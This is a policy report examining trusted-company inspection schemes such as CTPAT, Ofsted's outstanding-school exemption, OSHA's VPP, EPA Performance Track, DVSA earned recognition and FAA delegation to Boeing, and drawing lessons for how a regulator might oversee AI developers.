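In a 2014 guide to the program's benefits, CBP told companies that validated importers were about 3.5 times less likely than nonmembers to face a security examination, and importers in the top tier 9 times less likely. GAO checked these claims against CBP's data for 2011 to 2015 and found that members' shipments did not consistently face fewer examinations or shorter delays than other shipments. It also found that validated members did not consistently fare better than members that CBP had only certified.

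The results surprised CTPAT's director. Her staff investigated and found apparent errors in the data, including the number of examinations on the southwest border in 2015. GAO concluded that CBP couldn't tell how much the program's members had benefited. CBP didn't correct the records to GAO's satisfaction until March 2019.

If CBP was inspecting members as often as everyone else, companies had paid for better security and received little in return. If it was inspecting them far less, it didn't know how much risk it was taking. Nobody could work out how lighter inspection had affected security without knowing how much lighter it was. A regulator overseeing only a few AI developers could easily avoid this problem by recording the hours its examiners spend on each developer and the days each approval takes.

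Poor records also made it harder for CBP to carry out its baseline inspections. After a 2015 software update, the program's database sometimes changed members' certification dates. Each specialist had to go through the files of 80 to 100 companies by hand to find out which were due for a visit in 2016.

### What happened after an incident

CBP's guidance told staff to investigate every security incident that involved a member, decide who was at fault and choose a penalty. An incident might be marijuana in a truck or counterfeit goods on a ship. GAO's 2026 audit found that 480 members had been involved in about 2,200 incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, but CBP staff had carried out the full investigation only 35 times. Officials said that the guidance was out of date and that in practice the program's leaders decided which incidents to investigate.

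One of these members, an air carrier, was involved in a seizure of prescription medication in September 2021. Staff noted that they would not investigate but gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it had another incident the same day. By the end of September, it had been involved in 76 incidents since its return, and GAO found no sign that CBP had taken further action.

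The carrier may not have been to blame, since airlines transport cargo that other companies pack. CBP also began logging more kinds of incident around that time, which may explain some of the increase. But CBP needed to investigate whether the carrier's own security was at fault.

According to CBP's records, the agency suspended or removed about 35% of the members involved in incidents, though the true share may be lower because some records appear to be duplicates. CBP had no clear criteria for deciding which members to punish. In Harrington's model, companies comply partly because they know how they would lose the regulator's trust and how they could regain it. CTPAT's members couldn't know either of these things, which probably weakened their incentive to be careful.

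Officials also told GAO that they had not estimated how much work incidents would create, partly because they didn't expect members to be involved in any. CBP was therefore planning as if companies it had judged low-risk posed no risk. The law also required CBP to review its security criteria every year, but it couldn't document any review since 2020.

CBP agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, and by May 2026 GAO had marked them all as implemented. CBP now has a table that matches types of incident to penalties, and it plans to check a random sample of its incident records every quarter. These changes should make its decisions more consistent, but they don't show that the program makes cargo safer. Since 2003, GAO had been asking CBP to measure the program's results. GAO closed its 2008 recommendation on this when CBP presented tools that were still in development, then raised the issue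 again in 2026.

### Half of imports, 1% of incidents

CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain over the same five years. Members brought in about half of all imports by value but were involved in about 1% of the incidents. These figures don't necessarily mean that a dollar's worth of nonmembers' cargo was about 100 times as likely to be involved in an incident.

Much of this gap comes from parcels. Express carriers, which deliver door to door, accounted for 81% of all incidents. Small parcels can produce many seizures while adding little to the value of imports. Without the express carriers, about 41,000 incidents remain, and the members' 2,200 would be about 5% of them. If members also brought in half of this remaining cargo, the gap would shrink from about 100 times to about 18 times.

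CTPAT's log of members' incidents was also incomplete. Between 2020 and 2023, CBP recorded more than 76,000 seizures of counterfeit goods, but the log contained only two incidents involving intellectual property. In 2024 the program began logging small trademark violations, and it logged 374 in one year. The log also left out incidents that members reported themselves or that CBP's field offices discovered.

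The 1% figure also hides large differences between industries. CBP recorded 323 incidents on trains, while CTPAT's log has 208 involving member railroads. These counts come from different records, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that members were involved in a large share of train incidents.

Detection bias could explain much of the remaining difference. Suppose that trusted companies and other companies each send 100,000 shipments, and that 2% of each group's shipments contain contraband. If CBP inspects 1% of the trusted companies' shipments, it will catch 20 violations. If it inspects 5% of the other companies' shipments, it will catch 100. The other companies will appear to break the rules five times as often, even though each group sent 2,000 illegal shipments.

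If CBP had chosen these shipments at random, it could correct the error by counting violations per inspection, which would be 2% in both groups. But officers mostly inspect shipments that look risky, so that figure would also depend on how well they choose. In 2007 CBP began comparing member importers' compliance with that of other importers, but its target was "no significant deviation" between them, which is odd for a program meant to identify the more trustworthy companies.

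CBP's advertised inspection rates give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. If members really were 3.5 times less likely to be inspected, the 18-fold gap would shrink to about fivefold, and if they were 9 times less likely, it would shrink to about twofold. The missing counterfeits might explain some of the remaining gap, and so might selection, since companies that already had good security could join most easily. CTPAT may also have made its members safer, but these figures can't show that.

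A regulator comparing AI developers would face the same problems. A company that serves a billion users will probably have more incidents than one that serves a few banks. Before rewarding a developer for having few incidents, the regulator would need to adjust for how much people use each model and define an incident the same way for every developer.

### Would smugglers choose a trusted carrier?

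Smugglers can move from one company to another, while inspection schemes for factories assume that a violation stays at the company that committed it. If smugglers learn that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) rarely searches a certain company's trucks, they can hide drugs in one of them without the company's knowledge. Lighter inspection could therefore make an honest company a greater smuggling risk than it was before it joined the trusted-trader program.

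CBP began revalidating long-haul trucking firms at the Mexican border every year because of the danger of drug trafficking, while it planned to revisit most members only every three years. That was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that smugglers were seeking out trusted firms.

The 2026 audit contains some weak evidence that they were. Drugs accounted for 49% of the incidents involving members but only 27% of all incidents. Part of the difference is because CTPAT's log left out so many counterfeits. With counterfeits and other intellectual property cases excluded from both figures, the shares are 58% and 45%. Members may also work on routes where more drugs are smuggled. A better test would check whether random searches of the same trucking firms found more drugs after the firms gained access to the FAST lanes than before.

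Outsiders could exploit an AI developer's trusted status. A foreign government that wanted to plant a hidden flaw in a model might choose a developer whose models get a ten-day review instead of a thirty-day one. A criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack might prefer a company whose misuse controls nobody had inspected recently. A careless lab might sell its model to a trusted developer, which could release it under its own name with fewer checks.

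The developer's past conduct would give little warning of any of this, because it doesn't show who will try to exploit the developer next. CTPAT requires members to screen their employees and business partners for this reason. An AI regulator should check a trusted developer's computer security, staff vetting and suppliers at least as often as it checks other developers'.

### Does trust free inspectors for riskier cargo?

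CBP objected to some of the criticism in the 2005 audit. It said GAO had put too much emphasis on validation, that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership, and that the US government would find it very difficult to regulate security in other countries. CBP also argued that thousands of companies had taken concrete steps to improve their security through the program, and that trusting careful companies let it concentrate on riskier cargo. GAO accepted that CBP could protect the border with several layers of checks, but replied that a weakness in one layer could defeat the purpose of the others.

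CBP's argument about riskier cargo works if it trusts the right companies. Suppose again that trusted companies and others each send 100,000 shipments, and that CBP can inspect 10,000 in total. If it treats both groups equally, it inspects 5,000 from each. If it inspects trusted companies 3.5 times less often, it inspects about 2,200 of their shipments and 7,800 of the others. The results depend on where the contraband is:

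| Shipments that contain contraband | Violations caught with equal inspection | Violations caught when trusted companies get less |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of trusted, 3% of others | 200 | 256 |
| 2% of both | 200 | 200 |
| 3% of trusted, 1% of others | 200 | 144 |

In the first case, CBP catches 28% more violations with the same staff. In the second, it gains nothing, although trusted companies still get their goods faster. The third case could arise if smugglers moved to trusted carriers. CBP can't tell which case it is in unless it knows how often it inspects each group and what a random sample of each group's shipments contains.

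The table also treats all contraband as equally harmful. CBP created CTPAT mainly to keep out weapons of mass destruction, and in 2008 GAO knew of no case of one being shipped in a container. Every company, trusted or not, therefore had a perfect record on the danger that mattered most. The incidents auditors can count mostly involve drugs and counterfeits, and a company good at stopping those may not be as good at stopping a bomb. Catching 56 more illegal shipments elsewhere would not make up for missing a nuclear weapon in a trusted company's container.

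The same objection applies to AI. Finding more late reports from other developers would not make up for missing a trusted developer's model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Europe's version

The European Union has a similar program for companies that it calls authorized economic operators. When one member state grants a company this status, the others recognize it. CBP and the EU also recognize each other's programs. By July 2025 CBP had 19 such arrangements, covering 45 countries. It can accept a foreign agency's validation of a company instead of visiting the company itself.

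Mutual recognition saves companies and officials from repeating the same work. It also lets a company that satisfies one lenient agency get lighter inspections from many others. The European Court of Auditors, which reviewed the EU program in 2023, judged it solid but found that member states applied it unevenly. Governments that accept each other's tests of AI models would face the same risk. They could reduce it by repeating a random sample of each other's tests, as ARI proposes government examiners do with IVOs' work.

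In 2023 the European Commission proposed a more demanding trusted-trader status called "trust and check". Companies with this status would give customs officials continuous access to their electronic records, and in return they could release some goods without waiting for an official to act.

Continuous access to a trusted developer's records may suit AI better than simply inspecting the developer less often. The regulator could read test results, incident logs and release decisions as staff write them, and so discover a lapse within days instead of at the next annual visit. But the developer would still control what went into those records, so examiners would need to make occasional unannounced visits, repeat some of the tests and compare the logs with what staff actually do.

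## Evaluations of earned recognition

Customs officers could still open a trusted importer's container, but in 2012 England exempted its highest-rated schools from routine inspection altogether. The government ended the exemption in 2020, and inspectors set out to visit all of them. Few other regulators have exempted trusted organizations for so long and then gone back to see what had happened.

### Eight years of exemption

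Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to grade each one as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. A mainstream primary or secondary school was exempt from routine inspection if its latest grade was outstanding, however old that grade was. Other schools could expect a visit about every five years. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), the Department for Education wanted to reduce the burden of inspection and give strong schools more freedom.

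Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if exam results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly, for example by taking in another age group. In the 2018/19 school year it inspected 11% of exempt schools. But a school that raised no concerns could keep its exemption indefinitely. Schools kept it even when they became academies (state schools outside local government control), although each academy was legally a new school. An AI regulator would need a rule for similar cases, such as a merger between a trusted developer and a careless one.

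The exemption saved little money. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* put the average cost of an inspection at £7,200 in 2017-18. Inspecting 3,400 exempt schools every five years would have taken about 680 visits a year. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2020* (2020) shows that exempt schools still received 392 visits in 2018/19. The exemption therefore saved roughly £2 million that year, or about 5% of what Ofsted spent on inspecting state schools. The schools also saved the time and worry of preparing for visits, which is harder to price.

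Meanwhile, the gaps between inspections grew. In August 2017, 296 exempt schools had gone ten years or more without an inspection, and by 2020 more than 1,000 had. When the exemption ended in November 2020, 43% of exempt schools had not had a graded inspection for at least ten years, and another 38% had gone between five and ten. About a fifth of them had last been graded between 2006 and 2009 in a shorter, "reduced tariff" inspection, and that grade had earned them the exemption.

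Official statistics initially showed little change. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that 20% of all schools were rated outstanding in 2012 and 19% in 2021. The figure fell to 14% once inspectors had revisited most of the exempt schools. Ofsted also points out that inspecting weak schools more often gives them more chances to improve their grades than strong schools have to lose theirs. This form of detection bias can raise national figures even if schools stay the same.

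The Department for Education's *Removal of the outstanding exemption* (2020) reports that 90% of 3,726 consultation respondents, most of them teachers, headteachers and governors, favored ending the exemption. The school leaders' association ASCL also welcomed the return of inspections. Its magazine, *Leader* (2023), described the return as difficult to dispute because so many schools had changed their leaders, governors or staff.

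### What inspectors found

Ofsted began with the schools that had gone longest without an inspection. In 2021/22 it carried out graded inspections of 371 formerly exempt schools, which had waited more than 13 years on average. Only 17% of them remained outstanding, while 62% fell to good, 17% to requires improvement and 4% to inadequate. Among primary schools, 14% kept the top grade, compared with 25% of secondary schools.

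Most of these schools were still good, and inspectors found that 97% kept children safe. Worryingly, though, 21% fell below good. Ofsted had assessed the risks at these schools many times during the exemption and had never seen enough reason to visit them.

Those assessments appear to have worked poorly, judging by Ofsted's own figures. It carried out 2,900 inspections of outstanding schools during the exemption, all prompted by concerns or significant changes, and 20% found a school that was below good. The schools it had passed over for 13 years should have done much better, but almost the same share were below good when it finally inspected them. The comparison is rough because these later inspections followed a pandemic and used a tougher framework. Even so, the government conceded that there are "inherent limitations to a desk-based assessment based primarily on data".

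Exam data missed some of the problems that inspectors found in formerly outstanding secondary schools. FFT Education Datalab (2022), a research group, studied 104 of these schools and found that pupils had generally made more progress at those that kept the grade than at the others. But progress scores overlapped considerably between schools that inspectors rated good and those they rated as requiring improvement. Inspectors rated 21 schools below good overall, and they also rated 19 of these below good for leadership and management, which exam results measure only indirectly.

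An AI regulator that monitored a trusted developer from a distance could make the same mistake. The developer's published test scores might stay high while its safety team lost the authority to delay a release, and the regulator would not learn this without interviewing the staff.

### Worse schools or a harder test?

Ofsted's new inspection framework, introduced in September 2019, put more emphasis on the curriculum and set a higher bar for the top grade, but it does not seem to explain most of the downgrades. Among the exempt schools that Ofsted inspected, the share that lost the top grade was 84% in 2018/19, before the change, and 85% in 2019/20. In 2017/18, also under the old framework, it was 67%, according to Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2018* (2018).

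These figures don't rule out the possibility that the framework made inspections harder to pass, because Ofsted also changed how it chose schools. Before 2019/20, it mostly inspected exempt schools it was concerned about. It then also began to consider how long each school had gone without an inspection. That probably brought in stronger schools, so the share downgraded could have stayed the same even under a harder framework.

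Special schools, nursery schools and units for excluded pupils offer another comparison because they were never exempt. Of the outstanding ones that Ofsted inspected, 93% kept their grade in 2018/19 and 84% did under the new framework, which suggests that the framework made the grade harder to keep. Both figures include short visits that can't change a school's grade, so they probably understate the effect. FFT Education Datalab (2022) also concluded from the first inspections of autumn 2021 that the bar had risen, especially for primary schools. It expected some downgrades anyway because of regression to the mean. A school that got the top grade partly because inspectors came in a good week will tend to do worse next time, even if nothing has changed.

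Later results complicate the picture further. The table gives the share of schools that received an outstanding grade at a graded inspection:

| School's previous grade | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 16% | 21% | 39% |
| Good | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| None (new school) | 6% | 19% | 23% |

The first row includes a few schools that were never exempt. Among exempt schools alone, 17% kept their grade in the first year and 20% in the second, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2023). Over the whole period from 2021 to 2024, 30% kept their grade.

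New schools had no old grade to lose and no exemption to make them complacent, yet their results improved almost as sharply, so something changed for all schools. They may have been recovering from the pandemic. In *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, the journalist Whittaker quotes several people who suspected that inspectors had become more lenient because a coroner had ruled that an inspection contributed to the death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. Others told Whittaker that schools learn over time what a new framework rewards. Ofsted said there was "no clear reason".

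The order of inspections might also explain the rise, since Ofsted left the most recently inspected schools until last. But among secondary schools inspected in 2021/22, those that had waited longest did better. About half had waited 14 years or more, and 35% of these kept the top grade, which implies that only about 15% of the others did. The schools that had waited longest may have been unusually strong, since their results had never triggered a visit. The numbers are small, and no similar breakdown exists for primary schools, which made up most of the total.

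The fairest comparison comes from ungraded inspections in 2023/24, when inspectors applied the same framework to formerly exempt schools and to outstanding schools that had never been exempt. They doubted that the school still deserved the top grade in 38% of visits to formerly exempt schools and 26% of visits to the others. The gap is consistent with some harm from the exemption, but the groups contain different types of school, such as nursery and secondary schools, so it could have other causes.

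A tougher framework and the pandemic probably explain a large share of the early downgrades, and the order of inspections may explain some of the later improvement. Even in the year when the largest share of outstanding schools kept the grade, about six in ten lost it. Nobody can say how many of them declined because inspectors stayed away. Ofsted notes that a school may have declined years earlier, under different leaders.

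The government could have measured the exemption's effect by keeping a random tenth of the original 3,900 exempt schools on the normal five-year inspection cycle, then comparing how far standards fell in those schools and in the rest. Ofsted would have needed about 80 extra inspections a year, at a cost of less than £600,000. There are so few AI developers that a regulator would have to randomly select procedures instead of companies.

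Even a grade more than a decade old apparently helped to predict which schools were better, including when it no longer described them accurately. In each of the three years, formerly outstanding schools were about four times as likely as formerly good ones to receive the top grade. Some of that gap arose because Ofsted chose to inspect some of the good schools after seeing signs of decline. A regulator could reasonably use such a record to decide whom to visit first, but not to exempt anyone from visits.

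### Deaths at model workplaces

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has exempted model workplaces from routine inspection since 1982 through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). Unlike the English schools, these workplaces face a demanding entry test and regular reviews. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) explains that a site must have had a complete safety management system for at least a year, with committed managers, involved workers, ways to find and control hazards, and training. It must also have an injury rate below its industry's average and no willful violations in the previous three years. Three to five reviewers then spend about four days on site.

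Sites in the program's top tier, called Star, face another review every three to five years. OSHA still inspects any member after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. If a site no longer meets the requirements, OSHA must ask it to withdraw, and can expel it.

OSHA often failed to act on these rules. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. GAO found no record in the program's files of what its staff had done about any of these deaths, so it interviewed the staff and read the separate inspection records. OSHA let 17 of the sites stay in the program until their next scheduled review. One of them had three fatal accidents in five years. Another was cited for ten violations in connection with a death, seven of them serious and one concerning its injury log, and remained a Star site. Of the other 13 sites, five went on a year's probation, five withdrew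 and three were still under investigation.

The deaths don't show that VPP sites were unusually dangerous. If the federally run part of the program covered about half a million workers on average, 32 deaths in under six years is roughly one per 100,000 workers a year, compared with four or five nationally. But the national figure includes dangerous jobs such as logging and fishing, and nobody compared members with similar workplaces outside the program. The clearer failure is that OSHA so rarely reconsidered a site's trusted status after a death.

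OSHA had another reason to act because, in 2007, 12% of sites had three-year average injury rates above their industry's average. One site reported 10 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers when the industry average was 2.4. Another was still a Star site after exceeding its industry's average in each of the previous four years.

Even these figures may have been too low. In 35% of the cases that GAO could compare, OSHA's reviewers recorded a different injury rate from the one the site had reported. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's injury targets to pressure workers into not reporting injuries. Reviewers would have struggled to detect this underreporting because in almost 80% of cases they had not obtained the approval needed to look at medical records.

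AI developers could also be tempted to hide incidents. A regulator could reduce that temptation by withdrawing trust from developers that hide incidents, rather than from those that report many.

### A program that measured its own growth

VPP more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 sites to 2,174. OSHA gave each region a target for new members but had no similar targets for making workplaces safer. It also enrolled seven of its own offices as an example to other agencies. Several regional administrators told GAO that they would struggle to expand the program further with their existing staff.

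To save time, OSHA let two regions examine only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system, and it reviewed almost 10% of sites this way between 2000 and 2006. It later dropped the practice because the parts depend on each other. OSHA also used trained volunteers from other member sites for some reviews. These volunteers know the work well, but they have an interest in the program's reputation and may expect a colleague to review their own site the next year. If AI developers lent staff to review each other, this conflict of interest would be worse because there are so few developers.

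OSHA officials said that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, and that this was the best measure of success. But members needed low injury rates to join, so the comparison mostly reflects who was admitted. In 2004 GAO asked for a proper evaluation. OSHA then paid the polling company Gallup to survey members, but only 34% completed the questionnaire, nobody verified their answers, and two thirds of the report was about mentoring and outreach. In 2009 OSHA had no plans for another study.

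In response to GAO's criticism, the U.S. Department of Labor announced in June 2009 that OSHA would evaluate the program. In August, OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to run it more strictly (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). OSHA's later rules make a site inactive in the program while the agency investigates a death there. But in 2013 the department's inspector general reported in *Voluntary Protection Program* that OSHA was still keeping some sites in the program despite high injury rates or recent violations. No published study appears to have established whether joining the program prevents injuries.

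### The rise and fall of Performance Track

From 2000 to 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the National Environmental Performance Track, a program for cleaner factories and other facilities. To join, a facility needed a system for managing its effects on the environment, a good record of obeying environmental law, and commitments to improve further. The EPA gave members low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some administrative rules. Members had to reapply every three years, and the EPA could remove those that no longer met its criteria.

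In *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), the EPA's inspector general examined 30 members of the Performance Track program. Only two had met all their commitments to improve. Most had better records on compliance and toxic releases than others in their industries, but some had worse ones. The inspector general also criticized the EPA for lacking measures of whether the program achieved its goals.

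A company that promises a 20% cut in pollution and achieves 15% may deserve more credit than one that promises nothing. But the EPA was rewarding members partly for their promises, so if it didn't take missed commitments seriously, companies had little reason to promise only what they could deliver.

In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) used interviews, surveys and statistics to assess what the EPA's Performance Track program had achieved. They found that the EPA had no reliable basis for presenting members as the country's top environmental performers. Members differed most from similar facilities in their eagerness to engage with government and their communities. The EPA also couldn't show that membership had made any facility cleaner. It closed the program in 2009, soon after a new administration took office.

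This selection effect could easily mislead an AI regulator. A developer that joins advisory panels, signs pledges and answers emails quickly will seem trustworthy to officials, but it may just have a large policy team. Coglianese and Nash's finding suggests that officials should look at a company's performance before giving it credit for cooperating.

The program also offered small rewards, partly because the EPA could not waive requirements that Congress had written into law. Small rewards limited the damage if the EPA trusted the wrong company, but they also gave companies little reason to make expensive improvements. Larger rewards would have required a stricter entry test and more staff to apply it, which would have used up some of the time the EPA hoped to save.

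### Lorries and supermarkets that share their data

The UK's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) has tried to avoid long gaps by collecting data from trusted companies continuously. Its earned recognition scheme opened in 2018 for companies that run lorries, buses and coaches. To join, a company must have held an operator's license for at least two years, have a clean recent record with the regulator and pass an audit. It must also use approved software to track vehicle maintenance and drivers' hours.

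Every four weeks, the DVSA gets a report on whether the company is meeting set targets, such as inspecting its vehicles on time and keeping drivers within their legal hours. In return, the DVSA is less likely to stop the company's vehicles at the roadside or visit its premises. Auditors return every two years. The DVSA can still stop a lorry with an obvious fault, and it can remove a company from the scheme if it keeps missing its targets.

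If a company started skipping brake inspections in March, the DVSA could learn about it in April, whereas Ofsted might have taken years to notice a similar decline in a school. Much of the data on drivers' hours comes from tachographs, in-vehicle devices that record driving time automatically, so a manager can't easily falsify it. Maintenance records are easier to falsify because a mechanic can tick a box without looking at the brakes.

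No published evaluation appears to show whether the scheme has made roads safer. Members' vehicles are probably better maintained than other companies' vehicles, but members needed good maintenance to join. The DVSA could learn more by stopping a random sample of members' and other companies' vehicles.

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) has tested a similar idea with some of Britain's largest supermarket chains. Local councils normally inspect each store separately, even when a chain runs the same food safety system in all of them. In the trials, the FSA looked at whether data from the chains' own checks could help it judge each company's compliance nationally. Such data could reveal a faulty refrigeration policy that affects 500 stores, which an officer visiting one store might mistake for a problem at that store alone. The trials tested how useful the data were, but they don't appear to have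 produced evidence on whether replacing store inspections would change how many customers get food poisoning.

The supermarket approach resembles overseeing AI developers as organizations, since a developer's procedures also affect all its products at once. Both approaches risk missing unexpected problems. A chain's auditors may look only for the problems the chain expects, while a council officer visiting a store may notice something nobody thought to record.

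### Companies that confess and companies that promise

Trusting a company's own data makes more sense if companies that report on themselves are more careful. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) tested this by comparing facilities that had reported their own violations under the EPA's audit policy with facilities that had not. Under that policy, a company that finds a violation, promptly reports it and fixes it can receive a much smaller penalty. Regulators inspected the self-reporters less often afterwards, and the self-reporters went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. In this case, lighter oversight seems to have gone to companies that deserved it.

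*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program were improving no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. The industry's trade association created the program after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to a safety and environmental code, but during the years studied, the association neither expelled anyone for breaking it nor had outsiders check their conduct.

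These results are compatible because the companies did different things. A company that reports its own violation gives the regulator specific, potentially embarrassing information, and the regulator can check whether the company fixed the problem. A company that joined Responsible Care made only a general promise, and it could benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the work to others. The program had no outside checks or expulsions, so it could not keep such companies out.

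Neither study was an experiment. Companies that report their own violations may already have decided to improve, for example after hiring a new environmental manager, so the report may be a sign of progress rather than its cause. A regulator can still use self-reports to judge which companies to trust, but if it announces that self-reporting will earn fewer inspections, careless companies might report trivial violations to get the reward.

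In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel also found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. A regulator that visits much less often in response to a sincere promise may therefore remove some of the pressure on the company to keep it.

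The chemical industry's Responsible Care program may have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. AI developers may likewise guard well against the theft of their models, which would hurt their own business, and less well against misuse that harms strangers. If so, a regulator would have more reason to trust a developer's own checks on security than its checks on misuse.

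### What seems to separate good schemes from bad ones

No study compares schemes that differ in only one feature. Most of the evidence comes from schemes that lacked a safeguard and had problems. This evidence is a reason to include the safeguard, but it doesn't prove that the safeguard works.

An expiry date would have prevented the worst cases in England, where some schools held grades older than their pupils. But VPP and Performance Track both had regular renewals and still kept members that fell short. Renewal helps only if the regulator conducts a new examination of the company and is willing to refuse it. An AI developer's status should also expire far sooner than a school's, perhaps after a year or whenever the developer changes how it trains or deploys its models.

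Trusted status should be quick to remove when something goes wrong, because the next renewal can be years away. OSHA took no action on more than half of the sites with deaths until their next scheduled review, and the managers of the customs program CTPAT often took no action after an incident. Officials who have recruited a member may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Automatically suspending trusted status after a serious incident, until someone has investigated, would spare them from deciding against a company they know. The suspension should only return the company to normal checks, because a harsher penalty would give it a strong reason to hide the incident.

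Live data can reveal a decline sooner, but only if they cover the problems that matter. The DVSA's scheme is the best model for collecting such data.

Ofsted had plenty of data on exempt schools, yet about a fifth of those it revisited in 2021/22 had fallen below good without the data raising enough concern to prompt a visit. Nearly all the secondary schools among them had weak leadership, which exam results don't measure directly. OSHA's data were worse because members supplied injury rates that OSHA's reviewers often contradicted. An AI regulator should prefer records that a developer's systems produce automatically, such as logs of which safety tests ran and when, over summaries that the developer's staff write.

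Of the safeguards, unannounced checks have the least direct evidence, because none of these schemes tested them against scheduled ones. The case for them is that companies can prepare for expiry dates and scheduled audits, and shared data cover only what somebody decided to record. The randomized workplace inspections in the United States reduced injuries, and banks did better when examiners came more often, so occasional visits to trusted companies are probably worthwhile even when nothing seems wrong. If a regulator chooses some of those visits at random, it also learns how often its trust is misplaced, which neither OSHA nor the EPA could say about the members of its own program.

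## Accident investigations in aircraft certification and nuclear power

Unlike schools and factories, airliners and nuclear reactors fail too rarely for researchers to learn much by counting failures, so much of the evidence about their regulators comes from investigations of individual disasters and near misses. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant are especially useful because in both cases the regulator relied heavily on a company it considered competent.

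### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

A new airliner needs two kinds of approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate confirms that the design meets safety rules. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA delegates much of the work behind both certificates to the manufacturer's own staff. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a company with a standing authorization from the FAA chooses employees, called authorized representatives, to make findings on the FAA's behalf, such as whether a part passes a required test. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and should keep those on anything new or critical to safety. It then reviews the representatives' work, concentrating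 on the riskiest parts, and issues the type certificate. The company still pays and supervises the representatives.

The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers partly because their engineers know the aircraft best, and partly because the agency has too few people to do the work itself. Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate.

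Delegation is different from rewarding a company for a good record. A company needs experience to get the authorization, but the FAA delegated more to Boeing when Boeing's record was poor. In December 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle two enforcement cases and 11 other investigations. The FAA had found, among other problems, that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. The FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX in 2013, and by November 2016, less than a year after the settlement, it had delegated 79 of 91. The MAX is therefore better evidence about the dangers of delegation than about whether companies with good records deserve fewer checks.

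The FAA had also reduced its direct contact with the representatives. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under the current system, fully introduced in 2009, Boeing appoints its own representatives, and their managers pass most questions on to the FAA. This saves the FAA from answering many routine inquiries, but a worried engineer may have to go through the company to reach the regulator.

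### A new aircraft approved as an old one

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing type certificate instead of seeking a new one. Modern systems for alerting pilots to faults had been common in new designs since 1982, but the FAA let Boeing leave one out because it accepted the company's argument that adding it to a 737 would be impractical and expensive.

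Boeing wanted pilots who flew the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and held options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

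In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. According to an email summarizing their meeting, an authorized representative agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that those at the meeting had decided to keep using the name MCAS.

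In March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing didn't reassess what would happen if part of the redesigned MCAS failed. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers who had approved the redesign, told investigators he hadn't known that the system depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

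In 2015, one authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, one raised concerns about faulty readings and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing made minor adjustments but found no real violation of its requirements, and nobody passed the concerns on to the FAA. In an internal survey that November, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

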